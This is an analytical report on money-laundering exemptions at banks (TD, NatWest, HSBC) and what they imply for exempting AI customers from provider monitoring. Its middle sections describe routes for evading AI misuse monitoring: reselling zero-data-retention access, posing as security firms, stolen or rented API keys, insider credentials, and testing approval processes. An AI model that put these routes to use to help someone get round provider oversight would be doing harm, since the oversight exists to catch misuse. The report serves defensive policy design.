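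A bank that knows little about a customer can still limit what the customer can do, as India does with its small accounts. The third network at TD shows how such limits can fail. It brought money into about 30 accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. TD limited daily withdrawals, and its policy allowed no more than 15 debit cards for each business account. But staff didn't enforce the card limit, and some accounts had as many as 46 cards, which let the network withdraw 40 to 50 times the daily limit for a personal account.

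Some branches accepted screenshots of passports as identification, and the network used the same passports repeatedly. Five employees acting for launderers took bribes of between $50 and $2,500 for each account they opened. People in Colombia made 194,940 withdrawals from those accounts, averaging about $200 each. A single $200 withdrawal isn't suspicious, so the pattern was clear only to someone who counted the cards and accounts together. A team of TD's analysts did that in 2019 and recommended tighter rules on opening accounts and an investigation of possible insiders. Managers abandoned proposed changes to the rules because they would require extra staff and affect the "customer experience".

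A limit on each account therefore works only if opening another account is difficult. India makes it difficult by requiring customers to appear before a bank officer. An AI provider that caps what each API key can do would need a similar barrier, because a new key usually takes seconds to create.

### The US exemption that survived

After the Bank of Boston case, the United States kept exemptions from cash reporting and later made them easier to use. By the 1990s the government was receiving more cash reports, formally called currency transaction reports (CTRs), than it wanted, and Congress directed the Treasury in a 1994 law to reduce the number. In December 1995 the Treasury announced a plan to exempt companies listed on the national stock exchanges, in addition to governments and banks, according to Welling's *Treasury Announces Changes In CTR Exemptions & Wire Transfer Regulations*. A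 later FinCEN rule simplified the exemption for shops and other ordinary businesses.

The current rule, section 1020.315 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out who qualifies. Banks, public bodies, companies listed on the main exchanges and majority-owned subsidiaries of those companies qualify because of what they are. An unlisted business must operate legally in the United States and frequently make cash transactions of more than $10,000. It must also have held its account for at least two months, unless the bank has assessed its risk sooner. Businesses that regularly withdraw cash to pay their staff can qualify too.

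Unlisted businesses can't qualify for the cash-reporting exemption if they earn most of their income from certain activities, including selling cars, pawnbroking, gambling and practicing law, accountancy or medicine. The rule therefore excludes law firms and medical practices, which have some of the best reasons to ask an AI provider for confidentiality.

The bank must check at least once a year that each exempt company still qualifies, but not other banks or public bodies. It must also keep watching for suspicious transactions and report them. The exemption removes only the routine report to the government. The bank still has a record of every deposit, which its software and staff can examine.

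In return, the bank gets legal protection. In *BSA, OFAC, and The USA Patriot Act*, a presentation at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Costa (2002) told banks that regulators encouraged them to exempt every eligible customer and would not hold them liable for the missing reports. The protection does not apply if the bank has reason to believe the customer doesn't qualify. But when Congress's auditors reviewed the system in 2008, they found that many banks weren't using available exemptions. Some found it easier to file the reports than to document a customer's eligibility, and some feared criticism from examiners if they made a mistake.

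This system is the best example of an exemption that hasn't ended badly. It has lasted about three decades, and the government has broadened and simplified it. Its survival is only modest evidence that it is safe, because fewer reports also mean fewer chances to notice abuse. Its design is stronger evidence, because although a branch manager can still put the wrong family on the list, the family's deposits remain subject to monitoring and someone must review the exemption within a year.

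The routine reports may also be less valuable than they seem. TD filed hundreds of cash reports on transactions by Sze's network, but in 564 of them, covering $413 million, it failed to name Sze as the person handing over the money. Accurate reports would have helped investigators, but TD's own employees could see what Sze was doing, and the bank failed to act.

Exempting a bank customer from cash reporting keeps information from the government, whereas zero data retention keeps it from the AI provider, the only party able to monitor the customer. Experience with cash reporting therefore supports only exemptions that leave detection and records in place.

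### Why the checks failed

The table sorts the four main cases by cause.

| | Wrong rating at the start | Decision not revisited | Commercial pressure | Gap that nobody closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Boston | A manager exempted the Angiulos | Deposits continued for four years | No clear evidence | Examiners ignored warnings |
| HSBC | Mexico was "standard" despite public warnings | No change until May 2009 | Staffing freeze | No due diligence on affiliates |
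| NatWest | No, the first rating was high | The 2013 error lasted until 2016 | Little sign of it | Software read cash as cheques |
| TD Bank | Not the main problem | No systematic review after 2008 | Flat budgets | Most transactions were outside the software |

Better vetting at the start would have helped at Bank of Boston and at Monzo, but not much at NatWest, which had identified the risk correctly. In all four cases, nobody properly revisited an earlier decision, and a gap was left open. But NatWest's case also shows that a careless review can be worse than none, because the bulk re-rating apparently made Fowler Oldfield look safe. The bank has since introduced a monthly report to ensure that someone reviews any customer whose rating drops from high risk.

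The commercial pressure on banks was mostly to cut the cost of monitoring. There is much less evidence that they were protecting profitable customers. NatWest earned only about £400,000 in fees from Fowler Oldfield during the period of the offences, and lost money on the company overall because it never repaid a loan. An AI provider can likewise be tempted to exempt customers who bring in little revenue if reviewing their flagged requests is expensive.

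Some gaps stayed open because each person thought someone else was responsible. At TD, the executive in charge of compliance with US money-laundering law believed problems with the monitoring technology were outside her job. Throughout 2020 she received regular reports that flagged companies in Sze's network for unusual purchases of bank cheques. She didn't read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. Unless the contract makes clear who has to act, customer-held monitoring creates a similar risk, because the provider detects possible misuse and the customer investigates it.

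At both NatWest and TD, earlier alerts also made later ones less likely. NatWest's software learned from the alerts that investigators had closed. TD told some branches to stop reporting customers they had already reported, unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several employees concluded that the bank had decided to tolerate the activity. A trusted customer's record of alerts judged harmless can look like proof of innocence, even if nobody investigated them properly.

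### What enforcement cases leave out

The four cases in this section can show how relaxed checks fail, but not how often, because prosecutors don't bring cases about exemptions that worked. Suppose that banks relax checks on 10,000 customers, ten of them are criminals, and four of those ten cases reach court. Someone who reads only the court records will find four failures and no successes, although only 0.1% of the exemptions failed.

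A single failure can be very large even when failures are rare. NatWest's lawyer argued that the proposed fine was disproportionate for failing to monitor one customer, but that customer had deposited £288 million during the period of the offences.

Court records also leave out failures that nobody discovered. Outside investigators uncovered the crimes at HSBC and NatWest, and two of the three schemes at TD continued until law enforcement stepped in. This happened even though the banks had complete records and employees at NatWest and TD were raising the alarm. Investigators have probably missed other cases of this kind.

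TD provides some evidence that avoids part of this problem, because the same criminals also used other banks. Sze tried to launder money through many institutions and told investigators that TD had by far the most permissive policies. He moved about $474 million of his $653 million through it. The network that withdrew cash in Colombia made about 70% of its withdrawals there from TD accounts. TD's own managers acknowledged in 2019 that other banks had tightened their rules and that criminals were moving to TD as a result. Weak checks therefore attracted people whom competitors had turned away, so a bank could not safely predict its future rate of abuse from the customers it had before relaxing its rules.

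## How could a monitoring exemption be gamed?

Da Ying Sze took most of his money to TD Bank because its checks were the weakest he could find. Someone who plans to misuse an AI model would want a monitoring exemption for the same reason. They could pose as a legitimate firm, hide behind a real one, steal or rent an exempt account, work as an insider at an exempt company, buy access from a reseller, or behave well until the provider approves them.

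In published cases, people have used routes like these to reach AI models, but nearly all of the cases involve ordinary accounts or trusted access programmes. Those cases show that the routes exist but don't establish whether anyone has used them to avoid monitoring through an exemption. The exception is a reselling case in which the operator used zero data retention (ZDR).

### Reselling access to unknown users

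In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application, and the company investigated. The applicants proposed to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous, and these applicants planned to do it at a military institute.

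According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide the researchers' locations and used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide their questions. Its developers later routed biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

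Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic. The operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Anthropic's models through what Anthropic calls "ZDR partners". Anthropic doesn't name the ZDR partners or say who approved them. The most likely explanation is that an intermediary had the exemption and the researchers benefited from it without being vetted.

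The case is good evidence that ZDR can shield people the provider never meant to exempt, but weaker evidence of how much harm this does. The real-time classifier, which stays on under ZDR, blocked the original requests and gave Anthropic its first clue. Anthropic says the research continued and Claude later gave editorial help with it, but does not claim the scientists intended harm. Anthropic also published the case in the same month it was defending its 30-day retention rule to customers, so it had a reason to stress the abuse of ZDR.

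Reselling is common outside exempt accounts too. Anthropic found one account that relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days.

A ban on resale, like the one in OpenAI's Daybreak terms, gives the provider grounds to close a reseller's account but doesn't help it find the reseller. Usage statistics can help it do so. If a company with 40 employees sends requests at all hours, and more than 40 people could produce, the provider can ask why without reading the requests. Unusual traffic is easier to spot when the exemption covers a single internal application, like the imaginary hospital's summarising tool.

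### Posing as a legitimate firm

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, a handful of them successfully. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

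The group deceived a model, which is easier than deceiving a person who can call the firm. The case therefore shows that attackers choose this disguise, but it doesn't show that the disguise would win them an exemption. Anthropic's account mentions no exempt customer. If the group had held an exemption, Anthropic would have had less of the sustained pattern to detect.

A second set of cases involves false accounts on a much larger scale. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reselling network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts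 at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

Anthropic responded partly by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the pathways it said fraudsters exploited most. A provider might want to treat these categories generously, so this is the closest published evidence that favoured categories attract impostors. Anthropic doesn't report how many false applicants it turned away or link any of the accounts to a monitoring exemption.

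It caught the three companies partly through information that a provider can keep under ZDR. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times, and details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The content of the prompts also helped, because hundreds of accounts sent the same narrow kinds of prompt. An exemption would have removed some of this evidence, but far from all of it.

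To catch an impostor, a provider needs information that the applicant didn't supply. It can contact the firm using details from a public register, or ask a supposed security tester's clients whether they hired that tester. Identity documents alone are less reliable, because a real person can pass the check and someone else can then take over the account. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their verified sessions.

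### Using a real firm as a front

Calling a firm to verify it doesn't help when the firm is real. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites carried at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and their political slant appeared to depend on who was paying. Most of the articles Anthropic found got little response from real readers. In two of the influence campaigns Anthropic investigated, a working advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its ordinary business.

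According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious connection to itself, which sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect customers' exchanges with those models and use them for training.

Neither case involved a known monitoring exemption. But an agency like LKM could have answered most of a vetting team's questions truthfully, since it was a registered business with ordinary work to show. The gold dealer that banked with NatWest was also a real company.

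Finding out who ultimately owns an applicant, as banks must, would help with shell companies, but it would do little about an established agency whose owners take part in the scheme. Usage statistics wouldn't help much either, because an advertising agency can be expected to produce thousands of articles. A person or an automated system has to review a sample of the content to detect this kind of front.

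### Stealing or renting an exempt account

Theft is the best-documented method. Anthropic's September announcement reported that attackers had stolen or misused enterprise credentials, and its threat report from the same month shows how long such misuse can last. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

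Anthropic says a thief can sell a stolen key, use it for computing at the owner's expense, and hide their activity under the owner's name. A key stolen from an exempt customer would also let the thief operate without leaving a full record. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the stolen keys belonged to exempt customers. Many thieves collect whatever keys they find in public code and mobile apps, so they may get an exempt one only by luck. But they already test stolen credentials and grade them for resale, and they could presumably charge more for a key they knew was exempt.

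A provider can make a stolen key less useful by accepting it only from the customer's own network, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, or by making it expire quickly. It can also alert the owner when usage jumps, which works because the owner wants to stop the thief.

An owner who rents out the account, by contrast, would ignore the alert or explain it away if the provider asked. Much of the money Sze moved through TD went through accounts in other people's names. The "ZDR partners" in the chikungunya case may have had a similar arrangement, though Anthropic doesn't say that the partners knew who was using their service. To deter renting, the provider needs to receive some of the alerts itself and hold the account owner responsible for everything done through the account.

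Some intruders may not need a key. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) reports that they used a compromised employee computer and one of the company's internal AI tools. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) reports that they had spent months gaining access and had tampered with a developer tool.

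The theft shows a weakness in network restrictions, because an intruder who controls a company's own AI tool can send requests from the right network with a valid key. The company can limit the damage by restricting what the tool may do and requiring a person to approve large transfers or changes to security settings. The theft isn't known to have involved a monitoring exemption, and a provider's logs might not have prevented it.

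### Working from the inside

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Members of a private online forum gained access on the day the model was announced. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. They were still using the model regularly when Bloomberg revealed the breach on 21 April, though reportedly not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

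This was a failure of trusted access, and the reports don't describe a monitoring exemption. It still shows that a provider can approve an organisation while knowing little about the people who have its passwords. Fortune (2026) also attributes the breach partly to the contractor's access, so Anthropic's vetting of the organisations it chose directly would not have helped.

The risk of misuse grows with the number of people an exemption covers. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model in a given year, independently of the others. A company that exempts all 5,000 of its staff has about a 39% chance of at least one misuser (1 − 0.9999^5,000). If it exempts only the 20 people who handle confidential files, the chance falls to 0.2%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on it. Exempting named users for a particular purpose is therefore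 safer than exempting a whole company, and it also helps investigators know where to start.

### Behaving well until approved

A provider might require a clean record before granting an exemption. The criminals who took over people's identity checks also created verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and kept them for later operations. Somebody could prepare an AI account in the same way to meet the provider's requirement.

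A group of Russian freelancers is a less deliberate example. They opened accounts with Anthropic between late 2025 and early 2026, and in mid-May 2026 began using Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, which used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. The group may have done that work to earn a living, but a provider that reviewed any of those eight accounts would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic doesn't report that the group had or wanted an exemption.

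A waiting period would deter misusers who are in a hurry and make false accounts more expensive to maintain, but it would be a weaker obstacle to a government or a well-funded criminal group. A clean record also shows only how a customer behaves under full monitoring, while the provider needs to predict how they will behave under less. Exemptions that expire, combined with checks that continue after approval, address that problem more directly than a longer wait.

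### Why lighter monitoring attracts misusers

Economists call it "adverse selection" when the people who most want an offer are the ones the seller least wants as customers. It happens when buyers know something about themselves that the seller can't see. Health insurers face it because people who expect to fall ill have more reason to buy insurance.

A law firm that wants an exemption to protect its clients may be able to manage without one, but for someone planning an attack, the exemption could determine whether they get caught. Suppose 1 customer in 1,000 is a misuser, and half of misusers apply for an exemption but only 5% of innocent customers do. About 1% of applicants are then misusers, ten times the share among all customers. Even though 99% of applicants would be honest, existing customers would be a poor guide to the risk, as they were at TD.

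There is some evidence of this behaviour in AI. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to distil the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. They were avoiding safeguards that interfered with the answers, not the storage of their prompts, but the case shows that determined misusers compare protections and move to models with weaker ones.

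The strength of the effect depends on what the provider requires of applicants. Giving the owners' names and joining a call with the security team would take an honest hospital some time, but could expose a criminal. If the provider requires only a large contract, that mostly discourages applicants who can't afford one.

### Testing which identities pass

Misusers can also learn from being turned down. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) analysed this problem in CAPS, an American system that scored airline passengers by how closely they matched a secret profile of a terrorist. Security staff did extra searches on the passengers with the highest scores and on a few others chosen at random.

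A terrorist group can defeat a system that uses a profile to select airline passengers for extra searches, even without knowing the profile. The group sends unarmed members on ordinary flights and notes who gets an extra search. It then chooses members who have repeatedly avoided one for the real mission.

They compared two systems, each with enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. One picks all 8% at random, and the other picks 6% by profile and 2% at random. They assumed that a thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time and that the basic check everyone goes through catches one 25% of the time.

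| System | Chance of a thorough search | Chance of catching the terrorist |
|---|---|---|
| All searches random | 8% | 29% (0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92) |
| Profile, against someone certain to avoid it | 2% | 26% (0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98) |
| All searches random, with a basic check that catches 40% | 8% | 43% (0.75 × 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.92) |

The profile works better if terrorists can't test it. For example, if it flagged 40% of them, the second system would catch 46%. The case for random searches therefore depends on how easily terrorists can test the profile.

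Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of the number of trial flights and several assumptions about passengers' scores. The scores followed a bell curve, with terrorists scoring higher on average. Once a member had made four trial flights without an extra search, the profile system performed worse than the random one. After six, the scores were useless for catching that person. A more accurate profile made little difference, because the group needed only one member who could pass.

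The argument makes four main assumptions: that passengers can tell whether they have been picked out, that the profile stays the same long enough to learn from, that the group's members differ from one another, and that an unarmed trial flight carries no penalty. Real scores were secret, so the simulation can't show how many trial flights the actual system would have withstood.

The first assumption fits AI exemptions even better than airports. A passenger has to infer a low score from several uneventful trips, whereas an AI provider tells customers when it has approved their exemption. False accounts can supply the variety that the third assumption requires. The fourth fits less well, because an applicant who submits false documents has already given the provider a reason to ban them. A provider that records failed applications can make each test risky for the applicant.

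Misusers of AI already experiment to find what works. One company trying to extract Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. The company was testing the model's defences, but a team that patient could presumably test an approval process too.

At the airports, a passenger who avoided the profile still went through the basic check, which is why the first two rows of the table differ by only three percentage points. A customer with ZDR also avoids much of the basic check, so learning how to get into the favoured group gives a bigger advantage than it did at the airports.

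### How many checks should low-risk customers get?

If a provider can check only some customers, it seems sensible to check the riskiest ones most. In his 2009 paper *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press worked out how far to take this. His model has one culprit in a population of N people. The authorities know exactly how likely each person is to be the culprit, and they always recognise the culprit when they check them. But they keep no record of whom they have checked, like guards at a checkpoint that the same people pass through many times.

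Let p be the probability that a particular person is the culprit, and q the probability that any given check falls on that person. If that person is the culprit, finding them takes 1/q checks on average, so the expected number of checks is the sum of p/q across the population.

If checks are random, q is 1/N for everyone and the sum is N. If the authorities check people in proportion to their risk, q equals p, so each person contributes exactly 1 to the sum and the total is again N. This kind of profiling does no better than random checks because the authorities waste too many checks on the same innocent high-risk people.

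The best rule lies in between, with q proportional to the square root of p. For example, if one person is nine times as likely as another to be a terrorist, guards should check that person three times as often, according to Scientific American's *Math against Profiling*.

The gain from the square-root rule can be modest. If 100 of 1,000 customers are each nine times as likely as any of the others to be the misuser, random checking and proportional checking both need 1,000 checks on average to find the misuser, while the square-root rule needs 800. The rule gives the high-risk group 25% of the checks, compared with 10% under random checking and 50% under proportional checking.

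Press's rule supports lighter monitoring for low-risk customers, but it rules out exempting them entirely. If q is zero for a customer who might be the misuser, p/q becomes infinite, meaning the provider would never find them.

Press also considered checks that can fail. If a check on the culprit succeeds with probability s, the best q is proportional to the square root of p/s, so people whose guilt is harder to detect need more checks. Suppose exempt customers are a quarter as likely as others to be misusers, but a check detects their misuse 10% of the time and other customers' misuse 60% of the time. The rule would give each exempt customer about 22% more checks than an ordinary one (the square root of 6/4 is 1.22), because the lower detection rate outweighs the lower risk.

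These results don't transfer directly to AI. A provider can record whom it has checked, so going through the 1,000 customers once, riskiest first, would take only about 300 checks on average. But a second check isn't necessarily wasted, because a customer who was innocent in March may have a thief using their key in April. Press also assumed that the authorities know everyone's risk exactly and that nobody changes their behaviour to look safer. Chakrabarti and Strauss's argument suggests that the second assumption is the more dangerous one for a provider, and it strengthens the case for some random checks.

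### An example with 100 misusers

Suppose 100 misusers each apply for an exemption 20 times, and each application has an independent 5% chance of passing vetting. About 64 of them would eventually get an exemption (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%), even though vetting rejects 95% of false applications.

Standard monitoring misses 40% of misusers, and monitoring of exempt customers misses 90%. Without an exemption, 40 of the 100 misusers would go undetected. With it, the provider would miss about 58 of the 64 who got the exemption and 14 of the 36 who didn't, or 72 in total.

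The provider can reduce this number by allowing only three applications, or by returning a random quarter of exempt customers to standard monitoring under terms that every exempt customer accepts in advance.

| Arrangement | Misusers who get an exemption | Misusers who go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 0 | 40 |
| 20 attempts each | 64 | 72 |
| 20 attempts, with a quarter sampled | 64 | 64 |
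| 3 attempts each | 14 | 47 |
| 3 attempts, with a quarter sampled | 14 | 45 |

On these figures, limiting applications helps much more than sampling, because it stops most misusers from reaching the exempt tier. But the limit works only if the provider can tell when two applications come from the same person. Someone with seven false identities could make three attempts with each, or 21 in total, and the limit would achieve nothing. Sampling doesn't require the provider to recognise anyone, so it still works when the vetting has failed.

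Sampling may also be more effective than the table suggests. If the provider selected a new random quarter of exempt customers for full monitoring each month, a misuser would have only an 18% chance of avoiding selection for six months (0.75^6). Being selected doesn't guarantee detection, but someone planning a long operation would have to expect a period of full monitoring and might decide not to apply. The provider would have to keep the selection secret, since a misuser who knew about it could behave for that month. Honest customers would also sometimes lose the privacy they applied for. A law firm may not be able to accept that unless the checks are automated or its own staff do any reading.

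The result also depends heavily on assuming that attempts are independent. If an applicant always got the same decision, only five misusers would get in however often they applied, and 42 or 43 would go undetected. Real vetting probably falls between these two cases, since a second reviewer may miss what the first noticed, and an applicant can correct whatever gave them away.

The example leaves out two other effects. Some misusers wouldn't apply, which would lower the total, while the exemption might attract others from competitors. If it attracted another 50 who behaved like the first 100, about 108 of the 150 would go undetected under the 20-attempt rule.

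A limit on applications also affects honest customers whom the provider rejects by mistake. If vetting wrongly rejected a genuine clinic 30% of the time, again independently on each attempt, the clinic's chance of permanent rejection would be 30% with one attempt and less than 3% with three.

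## Whom did bank de-risking shut out, and what followed?

Banks have often turned away honest customers on purpose, because checking whether they were honest would have cost more than their business was worth. This differs from a vetting team turning away a genuine clinic by mistake.

### Why dropping a customer can be cheaper than checking it

To cover its fine over Fowler Oldfield, NatWest would need the fees of about 660 similar customers, all of them honest.

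Checks cost money too, and the cost doesn't shrink in proportion to the customer. Somebody has to find the owners, understand the business and examine the alerts, whether the account brings in £4,000 a year or £200,000. Roughly,

value of a customer to the bank = revenue − cost of checks − (chance of a missed crime × penalty).

For each of two invented customers, the bank has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of missing a crime, and the penalty for missing one is £20 million.

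| | Small remittance firm | Large manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £4,000 | £200,000 |
| Cost of checks | £6,000 | £8,000 |
| Chance of a missed crime × penalty | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Value to the bank | −£4,000 | £190,000 |

The two customers are equally risky, but the bank has a reason to drop only the remittance firm. It would keep the manufacturer until the chance of a missed crime reached almost 1%, nearly 100 times the remittance firm's. A bank that makes decisions this way sorts customers by revenue more than by risk.

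The remittance firm would be worth keeping only if the government abolished the penalty and the cost of the checks was also halved. With only the penalty gone, the firm would still lose the bank £2,000 a year. With only the cost of the checks halved, it would lose the bank £1,000 a year.

The FATF's *High-Level Synopsis of the Stocktake of the Unintended Consequences* (2021) defines the loss of a bank's services as de-risking only if the bank did not assess the particular customer and the bank's own ability to manage the risk. Most available figures count closed accounts and ended relationships without showing how the bank decided, so they overstate de-risking by an unknown amount.

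### The retreat of correspondent banks

The best figures are for correspondent banking. A bank in Samoa that wants to send dollars abroad, but has no branch in the United States, keeps an account with a bank that does. That bank, the correspondent, makes payments for the Samoan bank's customers without having met them. If a customer is laundering money, US prosecutors may pursue the correspondent, as they did when HSBC's American arm handled money from HSBC Mexico.

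Rice, von Peter and Boar measured these relationships in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. They used records from SWIFT, the network that carries most cross-border payment messages between banks. Between 2011 and 2018, the number of active correspondents fell by 20%, and country-to-country links fell from 10,800 to 9,800. The number and value of payments grew over the same period, so a general fall in demand can't explain the decline.

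Later figures from the CPMI (2023), a committee on payment systems that the BIS hosts, run to the end of 2022.

| Region | Fall in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Countries with a direct link to the average country, end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 19% | 82 |
| Asia | 30% | 43 |
| Eastern Europe | 34% | 63 |
| Rest of Europe | 34% | 83 |
| Africa | 34% | 24 |
| Oceania | 38% | 21 |
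| Rest of the Americas | 47% | 13 |

Africa lost the same share of its correspondent banks as western, northern and southern Europe did. That suggests banks were cutting back on correspondent banking as a whole for commercial reasons, and not only avoiding places with a bad reputation. But the average European country still had direct links to 83 other countries, while the average African country had 24, and the same percentage cut is a much more serious problem for a country with few links.

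The Pacific islands had few correspondent banking relationships to begin with. The World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025) reports that the region has lost 60% of them since 2011, twice the world average. (Oceania's figure in the table is lower because it includes Australia and New Zealand.) The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* reports losses ranging from 49% in Tonga to 78% in Timor-Leste.

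It is hard to tell whether the retreat has slowed since 2022. The CPMI had committed to annual reviews only until 2023, so its public series ends with data for 2022. *Cross-border payments* (Smets 2025), an October speech by a senior BIS economist, still relied on figures for 2011 to 2022.

Banks took some account of risk when they chose which countries to withdraw from. Rice and colleagues found that countries the FATF had repeatedly listed as high-risk lost 20 to 25 percentage points more of their correspondents than others, though a short spell on the list made little difference. Offshore financial centres and countries with a reputation for corruption also lost more, while growing economies lost fewer. Rice and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. It is a simple comparison across countries and can't show how a bank judged any particular respondent. A well-run bank may have lost its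 correspondent because it was based in a badly run country.

Few places lost access completely. Rice and colleagues examined nearly 46,000 pairs of countries and found a direct banking link in at least 14% of them. Another 74% could connect through one other country, and 6% through two. Eight destinations could not receive payments by any of these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send them either. The data miss some links between smaller countries, so fewer places may be cut off than these figures suggest, but some of the routes counted may be too slow or expensive to use.

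Smets explains that longer payment routes cost more partly because every bank along the way repeats the same compliance checks. In early 2025, sending $200 abroad cost an average of $13, or 6.5%. De-risking is only one possible cause of that price, and remittance prices have fallen over time in most countries, including most that lost correspondent banks. Rice and colleagues note that every country where prices rose had also lost correspondents, but so had almost every other country.

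### What happened to exporters

Exporters depend on correspondent banks to get paid. They also use letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller once the seller proves it has shipped the goods. An exporter can lose both services when its local bank loses a correspondent, even if nobody has doubts about the exporter.

*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest causal evidence. It covers a period in which US authorities sharply increased the penalties banks faced for violations. In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas was fined $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. It had set aside only $1.1 billion, and the previous record was the roughly $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012. Other correspondent banks had to raise their estimates of what a bad customer might cost them, and they spent more on checks.

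Borchert and colleagues surveyed local banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey to find out which had lost correspondent banks and when. They mapped those banks' branches and collected figures on nearby firms for 2011 to 2020. They then compared changes among firms near a branch of an affected bank with changes among firms in places that had no such branch. To take invented numbers, if exports fell from 100 to 90 in an affected town but rose from 100 to 104 in a similar unaffected town, the estimated effect would be a loss of 14.

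The method works only if exports in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Borchert and colleagues found that they had followed similar trends before the correspondents left, and that the departures were unrelated to a range of local firm and bank characteristics. They also got similar results when they matched firms to their own main bank.

Firms near affected branches became less likely to keep exporting, and those that continued exported less. They sold more at home, but not enough to offset the lost exports, so their total revenue fell and they later cut jobs. The losses persisted, which suggests that firms could not simply move to another bank. In a later version of the paper, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues add that small and medium-sized firms were hurt most and that some firms closed.

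Unaffected competitors in the same country do not seem to have fully made up for the lost orders. In the later version, countries more exposed to the retreat also exported less of the products concerned. In a separate analysis of 17 countries, growth in both exports and imports slowed more where more correspondent banks had left. Borchert and colleagues say this wider comparison is less able to isolate the cause.

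There is good evidence that the withdrawals hurt businesses they were not aimed at. The study doesn't estimate how much crime the withdrawals prevented, which we would also need to know to judge the policy fully.

### Remittance firms, charities and border businesses

For other groups, the evidence is mostly surveys, which can show that a problem exists but are much worse at showing its size or cause.

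Remittance firms need bank accounts to send migrants' earnings home. In 2015 the World Bank surveyed governments, banks and remittance firms for the G20 group of large economies (*Report on the G20 Survey on De-Risking Activities in the Remittance Market*, 2015). According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, nearly half of the 82 remittance firms that replied had lost at least one bank account in the previous year.

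The GPFI, the G20 body that commissioned the survey, acknowledged that few private companies had responded and that this limited how far the results could be generalised. Firms that had just lost an account also had more reason to respond than others did. If the World Bank had contacted 400 firms, and only a tenth of those that didn't respond had lost an account, the true share would be about 18% rather than nearly half.

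Nearly half of the banks that replied said they had closed at least one remittance firm's account that year, which makes the finding more credible because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. In a parallel World Bank survey on correspondent banking, 69% of banking authorities named remittance companies among those the withdrawals had hit hardest. Small and medium-sized domestic banks came next, at 44%, followed by small and medium-sized exporters, at 26%.

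Charities that work in war zones send money to places where banks expect to find terrorists. The Charity & Security Network's *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017) reported that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with financial services. The problems varied widely in seriousness. According to Devex's *De-risking is causing significant banking problems for two-thirds of US nonprofits*, 37% had transfers delayed and 33% faced higher fees, while banks refused to open accounts for 10% and closed the accounts of 6%.

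Only the refusals and closures fit the usual meaning of de-risking. A delay may mean that the bank is examining the payment, as the FATF wants, but it can still do harm. The World Bank's *De-risking impedes access to finance for non-profit organizations* mentions a charity that could not send immediate relief to the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. Torbati (2017), in *Most U.S. aid groups working abroad hobbled by banking barriers*, reports that 15% of charities had banking problems constantly or regularly, and that smaller charities were more likely to have them.

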